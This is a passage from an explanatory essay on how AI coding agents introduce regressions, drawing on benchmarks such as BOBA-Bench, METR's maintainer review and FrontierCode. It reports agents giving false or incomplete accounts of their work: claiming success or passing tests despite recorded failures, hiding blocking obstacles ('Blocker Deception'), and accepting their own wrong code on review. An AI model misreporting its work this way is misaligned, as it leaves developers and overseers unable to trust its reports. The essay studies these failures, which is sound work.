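The benchmark's rules may have made regressions more common than they are in practice. Both agents were told not to run tests, so the programmer could not find a broken test before submitting its work. Most teams run their tests before merging and would catch many of these regressions. But the benchmark counts only damage that some test detects, so it would miss a fault like the shop's lost invoice. Newer models consistently did better than older ones from the same company, so the rates have probably improved since March 2026. The benchmark has also grown, and *Runnable Commit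 Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) used a release with 226 tasks.

The experiment also gives reason to distrust a small diff. On the tasks they completed, all 20 models changed fewer lines than the human developers had. Yet the models' code scored worse on a maintainability index that is partly based on the number of separate paths through the code.

### An outage with a disputed cause

Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a single week in early March 2026, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, which cites the Financial Times. In one, on 5 March, shoppers could not reach the checkout, their account details or product prices for six hours. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* reports losses of 6.3 million orders that day and 120,000 in an outage on 2 March.

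A briefing note for a meeting about Amazon's outages, seen by the Financial Times, described a "trend of incidents" over recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). Roytburg, citing the Financial Times, reports that the reference to AI-assisted changes was deleted before the meeting.

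Amazon disputes this. It says that the outages were unrelated, that only one involved an AI tool, and that none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon adds that its systems let the engineer's error spread further than it should have. It also denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools, though The Safety Mag reports a 90-day period of extra approvals and documentation for critical code changes. Both accounts can be true if those rules apply regardless of how the code was written.

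Amazon has a motive to defend AI coding tools because it sells them, but the briefing note referred to AI-assisted changes in general and does not establish that AI wrote the code behind any particular outage. Amazon also did not identify in its statement which outage the bad advice contributed to, so nobody outside the company can attribute the lost orders to that advice. Woodruff warns that developers now ship AI-written code faster than they can properly review it, but concedes that no known outage can be blamed on such code.

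A June 2026 survey by New Relic, which sells software for monitoring live systems, covered 200 engineering leaders. Of these, 94% rated AI-written code as better than human-written code at the time of review, but 78% said they had seen more production incidents traceable to it. As paddo notes, the survey did not match reviewed changes with later failures, so it cannot establish the cause.

### Knowledge outside the repository

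If Amazon's account is right, the AI tool relied on a page that no longer matched the system. Someone who worked on that system every day might have known the page was out of date. The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur thought that programmers' knowledge of their system was the real product of programming and that the program text came second. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he supports this with the story of a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run.

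One group wrote a compiler that worked very well, and a second group set out to extend it. The second group was highly motivated and had the annotated code, full documentation, written design discussions and personal advice from the original group. Even so, in several major proposals it overlooked facilities that the compiler already had and that the documentation discussed at length. Its additions would have destroyed the power and simplicity of the design. The original group spotted the problems instantly and proposed simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the compiler without that guidance. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

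Naur says the original programmers had a theory of their program. He borrows the term from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom having a theory means being able to do something well and also to explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers with a theory of their program can explain what each part corresponds to in the outside world and why it is the way it is. They can also fit a new demand into the program because they recognise how it resembles something the program already does.

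A developer at the shop with such a theory would know that a subscription can represent money a customer still owes, and would remember that the billing job skips missing customers because of some old test accounts. If asked for a deletion button, the developer might notice that deleting an account resembles cancelling a subscription, and would then reuse the code that sends a final invoice when a subscription is cancelled.

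Naur says a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program keeps running. This becomes apparent when nobody can respond intelligently to a change request. He calls rebuilding the theory from documentation alone "strictly impossible" and advises a new team to consider rewriting the program from scratch. An agent that starts a session with only the request and the project's files is in much the same position as that new team.

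One reply is that much of this knowledge can be written down. A one-line instruction never to remove a customer who still owes money, placed in the file that the harness loads at the start of every session, would have saved the shop's invoices. Naur's story is also weaker evidence against written knowledge than it first appears, because the documentation did discuss the facilities that the second group overlooked. Part of the problem was finding and applying what was already written, and language models can read far more text in an hour than people can.

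In March 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code to discard an agent's older reasoning once, when a user resumed a session that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug made the program discard it again at every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The change had passed several human and automated reviews and multiple kinds of tests, and finding the cause took more than a week. When Anthropic later gave its AI reviewer the same change and the other repositories needed to understand it, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug but the older Opus 4.6 did not. This was one bug, and Anthropic already knew it was there, but the result suggests that some of what looks like human insight is access to the right files.

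Naur would answer that nobody can reduce a theory to rules, because it depends on similarities like those between faces or tunes, which people recognise without being able to state the criteria. This is a good argument against replacing programmers with a rulebook, but a weaker one against language models, which learn from examples and can pick up patterns nobody has stated.

Documents that describe code need to be updated when the code changes. In an incident that Al Hasan and Biswas examined, an agent relied on an eight-day-old instruction file and did not check the live code. It concluded that the login system was broken and proposed deleting working code to rebuild it. An impact analysis should therefore list the documents that depend on the code, along with the programs.

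Somebody also has to decide what to record, often before knowing what will matter. The billing job skipped missing customers, which hardly mattered until the developer asked for a deletion button. A file listing every such detail would be too long to maintain, and an agent can rediscover this one by reading the billing code when it needs to. But reading won't reveal a fact that isn't in any file the agent can open. If the marketing report that counts customers by their highest number is a spreadsheet on one employee's laptop, the agent will learn of it only if somebody mentions it or if it thinks to ask the right person.

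## How a mistake goes unreported and later work is built on it

The shop's agent reported its work as finished without mentioning the billing job, which it had never looked at. The developer merged the change and moved on to the next request.

When an assistant submits incorrect work as finished, nothing alerts the developer, so the next request starts from code that everybody assumes is correct.

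### Why an agent's own tests miss its mistakes

Tests that an agent writes for its own code can be based on the same misunderstanding as the code, as the shop's were. Those tests could have caught an error in carrying out the plan, such as removing the wrong row, but not a fault in the plan itself.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured how well an agent's own passing tests predict that its code is correct. They gave ten models long series of programming requests and graded every submission with tests the agents could not see. The agents ran tests of some kind before 97% of their submissions. Overall, 8.6% of submissions failed the hidden tests, and the rate was almost the same, 8.3%, for submissions that followed a passing run of the agent's own tests.

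The agents' tests are still useful, because an agent usually repairs whatever they expose before it submits. The failures that remain are therefore mostly ones its tests cannot detect. But a developer who sees only the final passing run learns little from it, since 59% of the silent misses followed a passing run.

In some cases the agent had a warning and submitted anyway. Cuadron and Gupta examined a separate sample of 300 silent misses. In at least 43 of them, the agent's own output showed a failing test that was still failing when the agent last mentioned it and failed again in the grading.

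### Reports that claim too much

The model writes an agent's closing summary from whatever remains in its context window. A confident sentence about passing tests is a likely way to end a programming session, whether or not the tests passed. The harness may also have condensed the session by then and dropped an early failure.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses "false success" for cases where an agent reports a task as complete although the system shows otherwise. For example, an airline's agent tells a customer that a refund has gone through, but the database has no record of it. In public records of simulated customer service, 45% of the failed airline sessions and 48% of the failed retail sessions ended this way.

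In telecom support, the share was only 3%. The simulated customer could check the system's state independently, which may have made the agents' reports more accurate. But customers could do this in only one of the three fields, so the difference could have another cause. The share also varied widely between models, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its recorded reasoning, the Qwen model tended to infer that an action should have succeeded, without checking whether it had.

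In Advani's other collection, which is closer to programming, coding agents operated email, payment and shopping apps through their programming interfaces, then recorded success or failure in a database. The agents recorded success in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed sessions. This figure is a poor guide to current rates because the models were older, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and Advani left out sessions without a record and agents that always recorded success. The comparison across tasks is more informative. False success made up 88% of failures on the easiest tasks and 70% on the hardest, so when an agent has failed, its report of success is no more trustworthy because the task was simple.

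Advani also had other language models read the customer-service sessions and judge whether the agent had succeeded. Given one false success and one real one, the best judge rated the false one as more doubtful 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges tended to treat confident closing language as evidence of completion, but false successes contain that language too. A simple statistical model trained on word patterns reached about 83%, but it needed labelled examples from the field where it would be used.

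Programming sessions show the same fault. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 16 programming scenarios, many based on interviews with developers about their recent work. Each agent works through every scenario twice, once with a neutral simulated user and once with a rude one, and language models review the full record of each session. The reviewers judged Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's result fit for purpose in only 11 of its 32 sessions. They flagged unreliable checking or reporting in seven sessions, including cases where the agent finally reported that tests had passed although the record contained failed checks. They found in five sessions that the delivered code was unusable or contradicted what the agent said it had achieved. The sample is small, and the reviewers are models. But a contradiction between a final report and a recorded failure is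 fairly easy to confirm, because both are in the record.

A report can also mislead by leaving something out. If the shop's agent could not find the sample invoices it needed for a test, it might make some up and report only that the test passed. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that its newest models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this in a section titled "Blocker Deception". In *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, Owen (2026) cites a New Stack headline that Astra is twice as likely to hide coding failures, and notes that the headline does not give the basis for the comparison.

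Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. This suggests that the models often have the information but leave it out unless prompted. Similarly, some models seldom asked questions until researchers encouraged them to.

### Twenty requests in a row

An unreported mistake matters more when further requests follow. Cuadron and Gupta, of Amazon, built BOBA-Bench to measure what happens over a series of requests.

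The study took 280 stretches of development history from 140 open-source Python projects and divided each into a chain of 20 consecutive requests. The hidden tests for each request were those the original developers had added at that step. A language model wrote the request from those tests without seeing the developers' code. Models from three families then all had to rate the request as containing enough information for a competent engineer to pass the tests.

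An agent receives the first request in a new conversation, edits and tests the code, and submits it when it judges the request satisfied. A separate program then runs the hidden tests for this request and all earlier ones, but the agent never sees the results. The second request starts a new conversation with the code the agent left. The agent is not told that the requests form a chain, and it has no information about earlier requests except what it can read in the project. Each of ten models attempted every chain eight times.

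On average, 51% of attempts ended with a project that passed every hidden test, though some of those had gone wrong along the way and recovered. Just over 39% got through all 20 requests without missing one or breaking a test that had passed. In the table, GLM and Kimi are models from the Chinese companies Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI.

| Model | Chains correct at the end | Chains with no miss or breakage | Chains with a regression | Requests completed within chains |
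|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 22.9% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 50.5% | 28.1% | 80.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 35.1% | 75.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5% | 38.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 39.8% | 30.1% | 73.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 73.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.3% | 37.6% | 37.8% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.2% | 33.3% | 42.2% | 71.8% |
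| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% | 42.8% | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 42.4% | 66.2% |

These figures will soon be out of date. The share of chains correct at the end rose from 39% with Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, to 67% with Opus 5.5, released that September. The ten models do not include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Changing the harness made less difference than changing the model. When Cuadron and Gupta ran four of the models on 58 chains under three other harnesses, none completed more chains than before, and some completed fewer.

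The benchmark is also narrower than real development. All the projects are in Python, and half of them had 424 lines of code or fewer when their first chain began. The hidden tests check fixed behaviour, so they cannot measure whether the code is readable or does what a user wanted. Language models wrote and checked the requests, and results from a planned human review of a sample are not yet available.

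The rules also removed some protections that a real team would have. The agents were told not to modify tests, and the hidden tests were never added to the project, so later requests started without the tests that normally accumulate as software grows. In a side experiment, Cuadron and Gupta left the tests from earlier requests in the project, and two models' success rates on the next request rose by 4 to 5 percentage points.

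Closing the conversation after each request may have done more harm. In earlier runs, which kept one conversation open through the whole chain, Claude Fable 5 passed all 20 requests in 66% of chains. When each request started a new conversation, it completed only 38% of chains without a miss or breakage. The two sets of runs also differed in other ways, so the gap is only weak evidence that remembering earlier requests helps prevent these failures.

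### How small failure rates add up

Cuadron and Gupta report that agents complete about 95% of requests taken one at a time, yet the last column of the table runs from 66% to 84%. The 95% is for requests that start from verified code, where all earlier work passes its hidden tests. The table's figures are lower because they come from chains of requests, where agents may have to build on work that fails its tests, and a request counts as complete only if those tests now pass as well. One old failure can therefore make every later request count as incomplete, even when the agent completes the new work correctly.

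In the grading records, 73.0% of the 55,545 requests in the models' first attempts ended with every test passing. Another 18.3% had no new failure but still had an earlier one, and 8.6% brought a new failure. Most of the requests that ended with a failing test therefore had only earlier failures that nobody had repaired.

Small risks add up here as they did in *SWE-CI*. As long as a chain was clean, with no miss or regression so far, the chance that the next request would spoil it was about 3% for the best model and 6% for the weakest. It did not fall as the chain went on. If h is this chance, the share of chains that stay clean through 20 requests is

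(1 − h)²⁰

An agent that fails on 3% of requests has a 0.97²⁰, or 54%, chance of completing a chain of 20 requests without a failure. At a 6% failure rate, the chance is 0.94²⁰, or 29%. The measured shares of clean chains were close to these figures, at 56% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 28% for Claude Opus 4.8. Halving the failure rate from 6% to 3% therefore nearly doubles the share of clean chains. To complete 20 requests cleanly nine times out of ten, an agent would need a failure rate of about 0.5%, or one failure in 190 requests.

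The formula applies the average risk to every request, but some requests are riskier than others. All ten models failed 44 of the 280 chains on their first attempts. If the models had failed independently, the expected number would have been 0.2. Some requests are evidently hard for every model, so giving the same request to a second model reduces the risk of failure by less than the separate failure rates suggest.

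The formula also doesn't account for what happens after the first failure, and the agents seldom recovered from one. Of 12,401 tests that failed at some point in the first attempts, only 27% later passed again, usually within one or two requests. About three-quarters were still failing at the end. New failures occurred in 15.8% of requests when the project already contained a failure, compared with 6.6% when it did not.

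### Who wrote the code and whether anyone checked it

The higher failure rate on damaged projects could be because agents write code that is hard to build on, because unnoticed mistakes mislead later work, or because some projects are harder than others. Cuadron and Gupta separated these explanations by giving models the same requests on different versions of a project.

One test of the effect of authorship compared code written by the original developers with code written by the agent. In both versions, all earlier requests had passed the hidden tests. Across eleven models, success at the next request ranged from 3.6 percentage points lower on the agent's code to 0.8 points higher, and averaged one point lower. The drop was statistically clear for only three models. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 96.5% of requests on human code and 95.9% on its own. Agent code that has passed the hidden tests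 is therefore nearly as good a base as human code for passing the next set of tests. The tests do not measure whether people find it equally easy to maintain.

Whether the earlier code had been verified mattered much more. The researchers had five models continue from a silent miss as if nothing had happened, and counted only failures on the next request's own tests. The failure rate averaged 18 percentage points higher than when the models built on verified code. For GPT-6 Astra, it rose from 4.3% to 28.5%.

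Part of this rise comes from the difficulty of the requests, because a hard stretch of a project can cause both the miss and the next failure. Three of the models therefore also attempted the same follow-up requests on the developers' own code.

| Model | Failures after a silent miss | Failures on the developers' code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 21.8% | 13.1% | 8.7 points |
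| GPT-6 Astra | 28.5% | 13.5% | 15.0 points |
| Kimi K3 | 25.0% | 5.6% | 19.4 points |

An unnoticed mistake roughly doubled GPT-6 Astra's failure rate on the same requests and more than quadrupled Kimi K3's. The figure for Claude Fable 5 is uncertain enough that the mistake may have made no difference, which is not true of the other two.

This probably happens because an agent in a new conversation treats the existing code as evidence of how the system should behave. Suppose the shop's developer next asks for a page that shows former customers their old invoices. The agent finds that people who deleted their accounts have no invoice for their final month. Nothing in the project marks this as a fault, so the agent may design the page around the missing invoices, and perhaps write a test that expects no invoice for the final month. A developer who later repairs the billing job would see that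 test fail and might conclude the repair was wrong.

### What the agents got wrong

Cuadron and Gupta used a language model to label the cause of each of the 4,787 new failures from its record. Regressions were the most common cause of a chain's first failure, at 44%. Across all failures, 28% were regressions, 14% came from the agent leaving part of the request undone, and 11% came from wrong logic. In another 7%, the new code was correct but the program never reached it by the route that the tests used. Cuadron and Gupta count the agents' trust in their own tests as a further cause, because it let all these mistakes through to submission.

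When an agent broke existing behaviour, it had usually built that behaviour itself. Of the 1,251 regressions in which an older test failed, 1,111 involved a test from an earlier request in the same chain. In 38.5% of first failures, every test of the new request passed and only older behaviour broke. A reviewer who tried only the new feature would have accepted all of these changes.

One traced case comes from cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs. Request 8 asked for three decorators, which are short labels that a programmer places above a function to change how it works. Two of them had to register the function as a command when used alone. GPT-5.6 built this correctly. Request 9 asked for the three decorators to work together on one function and did not mention using them alone.

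In its new conversation, GPT-5.6 searched the project's history for older behaviour to preserve. It found that the latest commit, its own previous work, had introduced the decorators, and concluded that there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It redesigned two of them and, after the relevant visible tests passed, reported that implementation and validation were complete. The test for request 9 passed, but two tests from request 8 failed and were still failing at the end of the chain.

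The agent was right to ask whether anybody depended on the code, but it concluded that nobody did because the code was new. Three other OpenAI and Moonshot models and Claude Opus 4.8 broke the same two tests, while five models completed the request. A developer who had just made request 8 would have known without searching that the decorators had to keep working on their own.

The labels are only a rough guide, since two models that labelled the same failures in an earlier exercise chose the same cause 55% of the time. A second model reran 1,733 doubtful cases and attributed 795 of them to the hidden test, which was stricter than the request or conflicted with it. Those 795 cases are about one in six of all the failures, so the benchmark probably overstates how often the agents did wrong work. Nearly all the doubtful requests could be satisfied, though, since another model or another attempt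 had passed 1,679 of them.

### When one agent reviews another

A team could try to catch silent misses by asking a second agent to review the first one's work. Cuadron and Gupta tested this with 109 wrong implementations from each of the ten models, pairing every wrong implementation with a correct one of the same request by the same model. Every model reviewed all 2,180 items without knowing which model had written each one. The reviewers could write and run tests before deciding.

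The models' verdicts were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, rejected the wrong version and accepted the right one in only 19% of pairs.

The GPT models were strict reviewers, but each accepted 68% to 82% of its own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of those written by other models. The reviewers had no information about who wrote the code, so a plausible explanation is that a model interprets the request the same way when reviewing as it did when writing the code, and therefore accepts its earlier interpretation.

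Half of the implementations in this experiment were wrong, a much larger share than in ordinary work. Suppose instead that 86 of every 1,000 changes are wrong, which is the rate of new failures in the chains. At its measured rejection rates, Claude Opus 5.5 would reject 20 of those 86, along with 71 of the 914 correct changes. The developer would have to investigate 91 rejections to find 20 mistakes, and 66 mistakes would still get through.

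The agent that wrote each wrong implementation had already accepted it, so these mistakes were harder to spot than an average bug. The result applies to a reviewer who has the request, the project and a limited budget, and other review setups can do better.

### What one outside message recovers

The same agents made better use of a reliable external verdict. In one experiment, after a silent miss, five models were told that external verification had failed and that they should fix the project, but not what was wrong. Each agent had one round to make the repair in the original conversation.

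When a message told the models that something was wrong, they repaired between 29% and 45% of their mistakes. After a successful repair, they failed the next request 3% to 12% of the time, about as often as on work that had been right from the start. After an unsuccessful one, they failed it 23% to 31% of the time. Mistakes that are easy to repair may also do less harm, so the repair may not explain the whole difference. Three of the models also continued from the same broken code in a new conversation without the message. This did not help, so the benefit came from being told that something was wrong.

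Cuadron and Gupta tried three kinds of feedback on GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, again with the original conversation still open. Feedback with more specific information helped more.

| Feedback after a silent miss | Misses GPT-5.6 repaired | Misses Kimi K3 repaired |
|---|---|---|
| "Verification failed", once | 30.0% | 29.5% |
| The same message with the names of the failing tests, once | 46.4% | 46.8% |
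| "Verification failed", repeated for up to eight rounds | 53.9% | 58.7% |

Telling an agent once which tests failed worked about as well as telling it three times only that it had failed. The name of a failing test points to the faulty behaviour. Without it, the agent has to search for the mistake with the same understanding that produced it. Even after eight rounds, more than 40% of the misses remained.

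The researchers also applied the bare message to whole chains, using a fresh conversation for each repair. Average completion rose from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 percentage points depending on the model. But the share of chains with a regression also rose, by 3 to 9 points. An agent that starts a repair in a new conversation has to rediscover how the work fits together before fixing it, and sometimes breaks something else. Each chain also needed 47 to 294 more calls to the model.

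The outside check can help even if it sometimes rejects correct work. In a further experiment on 100 chains, the researchers rejected some correct submissions at random. GPT-5.6 completed 44 chains without any outside check and 60 with a perfect one. When the check wrongly rejected one correct submission in ten, the model still completed 58. When the check rejected half of them, the model completed 47, close to the result with no check. About 98% of the needless repair rounds left the work passing, but each one took time, and the few that broke something added up over 20 requests.

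The check doesn't require a person to read code. In these experiments, it came from tests that typically ran in 16 or 17 seconds, at an estimated computing cost of a tenth of a cent. Writing and maintaining such tests costs far more, and few teams would write a full set before every request. Cuadron and Gupta suggest that users run the result or try the feature before asking for anything that builds on it, then tell the agent what they saw.

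Somebody at the shop could do this without opening any files, by deleting a test customer's account on the staging system and checking the next run of invoices. Telling the agent "The invoice for March is missing" would give it more information than the bare message in the experiments did. But the person has to know that an invoice is due, while the hidden tests already contained the right answer to every request.

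## Why maintainers reject code that works

Hidden tests can't measure how hard the code will be for the next developer to read or change. Maintainers have to deal with that difficulty, so they sometimes reject a change that does exactly what somebody requested.

Suppose the shop's developer asks the agent to email customers a confirmation when they delete their accounts. The project already has a function that sends email, but it is called `notify` and sits in the folder for orders. The agent doesn't find it and writes a second one. The confirmations arrive and the tests pass. Six months later the shop moves to a new mail provider, and a developer updates `notify`. Customers still receive order confirmations, but the deletion emails stop.

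### Taste as a forecast

A maintainer who rejects the second email function is making a forecast. Let n be the number of times somebody will change how the shop sends email, q the chance each time that they overlook the copy, and F the time it takes to trace and repair the resulting fault. On average, the copy will cost

n × q × F

Suppose a coding agent working on a shop's software copies existing code instead of calling `notify`. If that code later needs four changes, maintainers have a 50% chance of overlooking the copy each time, and each resulting fault takes three hours to fix, the copy adds an expected six hours of work. Telling the agent to use `notify` takes ten minutes. If the shop is about to close, the code will need no more changes and the copy adds no work. The same code can therefore be poor in one project and acceptable in another, and maintainers cannot distinguish the two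 cases by testing its present behaviour.

The sum leaves out reading time. Every developer who opens the email code has to work out why there are two functions and whether the difference is deliberate. Experienced developers recognise a code structure that has caused them trouble before, as Böckeler did with the duplicated component, and rarely calculate any of this.

Another common fault is needless abstraction, where code handles cases that nobody has. A shop's developer who wants a function that erases an account might get a general system for removing records, with interchangeable methods for hiding, anonymising and erasing them, although the shop only erases them. Anyone who later wants to know how an account is erased has to open four files to find the one line that does it.

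An oversized diff makes review less reliable. If the agent also renames variables and tidies the layout of the account page, a 40-line change grows to 600 lines. The reviewer then has to find the line that deletes customer records among hundreds that do nothing new. Colleagues who were editing the same page also have to reconcile their work with the new names.

Redundant tests add maintenance work without catching more mistakes. If eight tests all press the delete button and check for the same message, any one of them would catch the same mistakes as all eight. When someone rewords the message, all eight fail and somebody has to correct each of them.

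A patch can remove a symptom without fixing its cause. Suppose an online shop's product pages show each review with its author's name, and a page crashes if a reviewer has deleted their account. If a developer tells an AI agent to stop the crash, the agent can make the page skip any review without an author. The page then loads, but those reviews disappear, and other code that looks up a deleted customer may still crash.

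### METR's blind review

In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of how often maintainers would reject AI-written code that passes its tests. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real GitHub issues in which an automatic grader runs tests on each fix. METR recruited two active maintainers from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). These three projects supplied 95 of the 500 issues.

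The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests by five models dating from mid-2024 to late 2025. The automatic grader had passed 265 of them and failed the other 31. METR included the failures to check whether the grader was rejecting good work, and found that it had done so on only one of the 27 issues involved. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a change. They either accepted it or requested changes, and gave their main reason.

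To measure how strict these reviewers were, METR mixed in 47 of the original human repairs, all of which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR divides every acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scores 34/68, or 50%.

After that adjustment, the maintainers would still not have merged roughly half of the AI-written repairs that passed the grader. Averaged over the models, their acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the grader's pass rate, or 35 points without the adjustment. When METR also counted repairs that the maintainers rated as more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the models' scores were still about half what the grader gave them.

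Maintainers rejected some repairs because they did not solve the problem in the issue, and others because they solved it but broke other code, although all of them had passed the tests. Complaints about code quality covered wordy code and departures from the project's standards. METR recorded one primary reason for each rejection, so a complaint about quality was recorded only when the reviewer found nothing more serious.

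Maintainers' reasons for rejecting code changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also flagged more of its repairs that passed the tests as functionally wrong. Acceptance rose little with Claude Opus 4, but many repairs that would earlier have failed the grader now drew only complaints about quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Anthropic models'.

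METR does not think the results show a fixed limit on what models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review, and METR expects that better prompting would resolve many of the complaints. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old. The reviewers also worked without the projects' usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human repairs, which would have made the baseline too high. But METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models.

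The baseline is imprecise because it rests on only 47 repairs. The true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. A model with a raw rate of 34% would score 62% against a baseline of 55%, but 42% against a baseline of 81%. The gap between test scores and maintainers' acceptance remains either way, but its size is uncertain. The evidence is weaker for METR's other finding, that acceptance rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. This difference shrinks and is no longer statistically significant when only the leading model at each date is counted, and it reverses for scikit-learn.

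### FrontierCode

Newer models have faced a stricter standard in FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 open-source developers built 150 tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The instructions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, a comparable benchmark. The agent also receives the project's guidelines on tests and style, and has to infer what else the maintainer wants.

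For each task, the maintainer wrote a rubric of weighted criteria. Some criteria are blockers, which cover faults that would stop a maintainer from merging the change, such as wrong behaviour, poor performance or edits outside the task's scope. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets, including lesser ones such as readability.

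Several checks correspond to the faults above. Oversized diffs break limits on which files an agent may touch and how many lines it may change. To find tests that prove nothing, the grader runs the agent's tests on the unrepaired code, where they have to fail, because a test that passes there cannot be detecting the repair. Another language model judges style and design against the maintainer's written criteria, so its mistakes affect the scores too.

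One task shows how fine these judgements can be. In a C++ project, the agent had to write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning the program prints. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly to standard error, the channel programs use for error messages. The output exactly matched that of the maintainer's preferred version. But if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the first line of each multi-line warning will go to the file and the rest to the screen. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the solution scored zero.

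In June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest average scores, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. On those 50, GPT-5.5 averaged 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 4.7%. Lu and colleagues separately report a pass rate, which is the share of changes a maintainer would merge.

Cognition has since revised the benchmark twice. *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) draws on 55% more projects than before and has 43% more blockers. Compared with version 1.1, the reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness. For example, if a user reports a bug that also exists in a parallel part of the code, the agent should fix it in both places without being told. The same models scored much lower on the new version.

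| Model | Score on version 1.1 | Score on version 2.0 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 points |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 points |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 points |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 points |
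| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 points |

In November, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on version 2.0, the highest score in its comparison. Fable 5.2 is 3.6 percentage points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 on the same version, although 49.1% is lower than the 54.6% Opus 5.5 scored on version 1.1. *FrontierCode 1.1*, a page by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, accordingly lists version 2.0 as a separate benchmark.

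The rule about blockers helps explain why the weaker models lost most. If a model has an independent 95% chance of satisfying each blocker, its chance of satisfying them all falls from 70% to 60% when a task goes from seven blockers to ten. At 85% per blocker, it falls from 32% to 20%, a much larger proportional loss. Small differences in how reliably models satisfy each blocker can therefore look like large differences in ability.

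Cognition benefits commercially if people believe that agents still need better judgement, and it competes with some of the companies it ranks. It also ranks its own model, SWE-2, and advertised that model's 50.0% on version 1.1 in *Introducing SWE-2* (2026). The new version moved SWE-2 from third place among these eight models to sixth, so Cognition does not appear to have made the revision to favour its own model. However, outsiders cannot inspect the rubrics, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to stop models learning the answers in training.

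### Whether the predicted costs arrive

A rubric for a single change records the maintainer's prediction but doesn't test it. SlopCodeBench (Orlanski et al., 2026) comes closer to a test by having agents extend their own earlier code as the specification grows. The agents choose the design, so their early decisions can make later work easier or harder.

Orlanski and colleagues track two signs of decay. Verbosity is the share of the code that is redundant or duplicated. Structural erosion is how much of a program's complexity is concentrated in functions that are already complex. The shop's code would erode this way if every new request about former customers added another condition to the deletion function. Eventually the function would also handle refunds, newsletters and unpaid invoices, and nobody could safely change one of them alone.

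Both measures rose in most of the agents' runs but stayed roughly level in human-maintained projects. Prompts that asked for cleaner code improved the first version but did not stop the code from getting worse after that. The models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better. The measures also count features that maintainers dislike, without recording how much time people lost to them.

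Cuadron and Gupta, however, found that models build almost as well on verified agent-written code as on human code. If most future changes come from agents that can read a whole project in minutes, a duplicated function may cause less trouble than a maintainer's experience with human colleagues suggests. But they tested the verified code only on the next request, and many of the projects were small, so the agents had few old copies of functions to overlook.

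### Knowledge or preference

In METR's study, the maintainers rejected about 15 of 47 human-written fixes that their own projects had already merged. This suggests that taste involves more than knowing what makes code good. It is probably more than personal preference too, since companies keep people on for their taste and train models on it.

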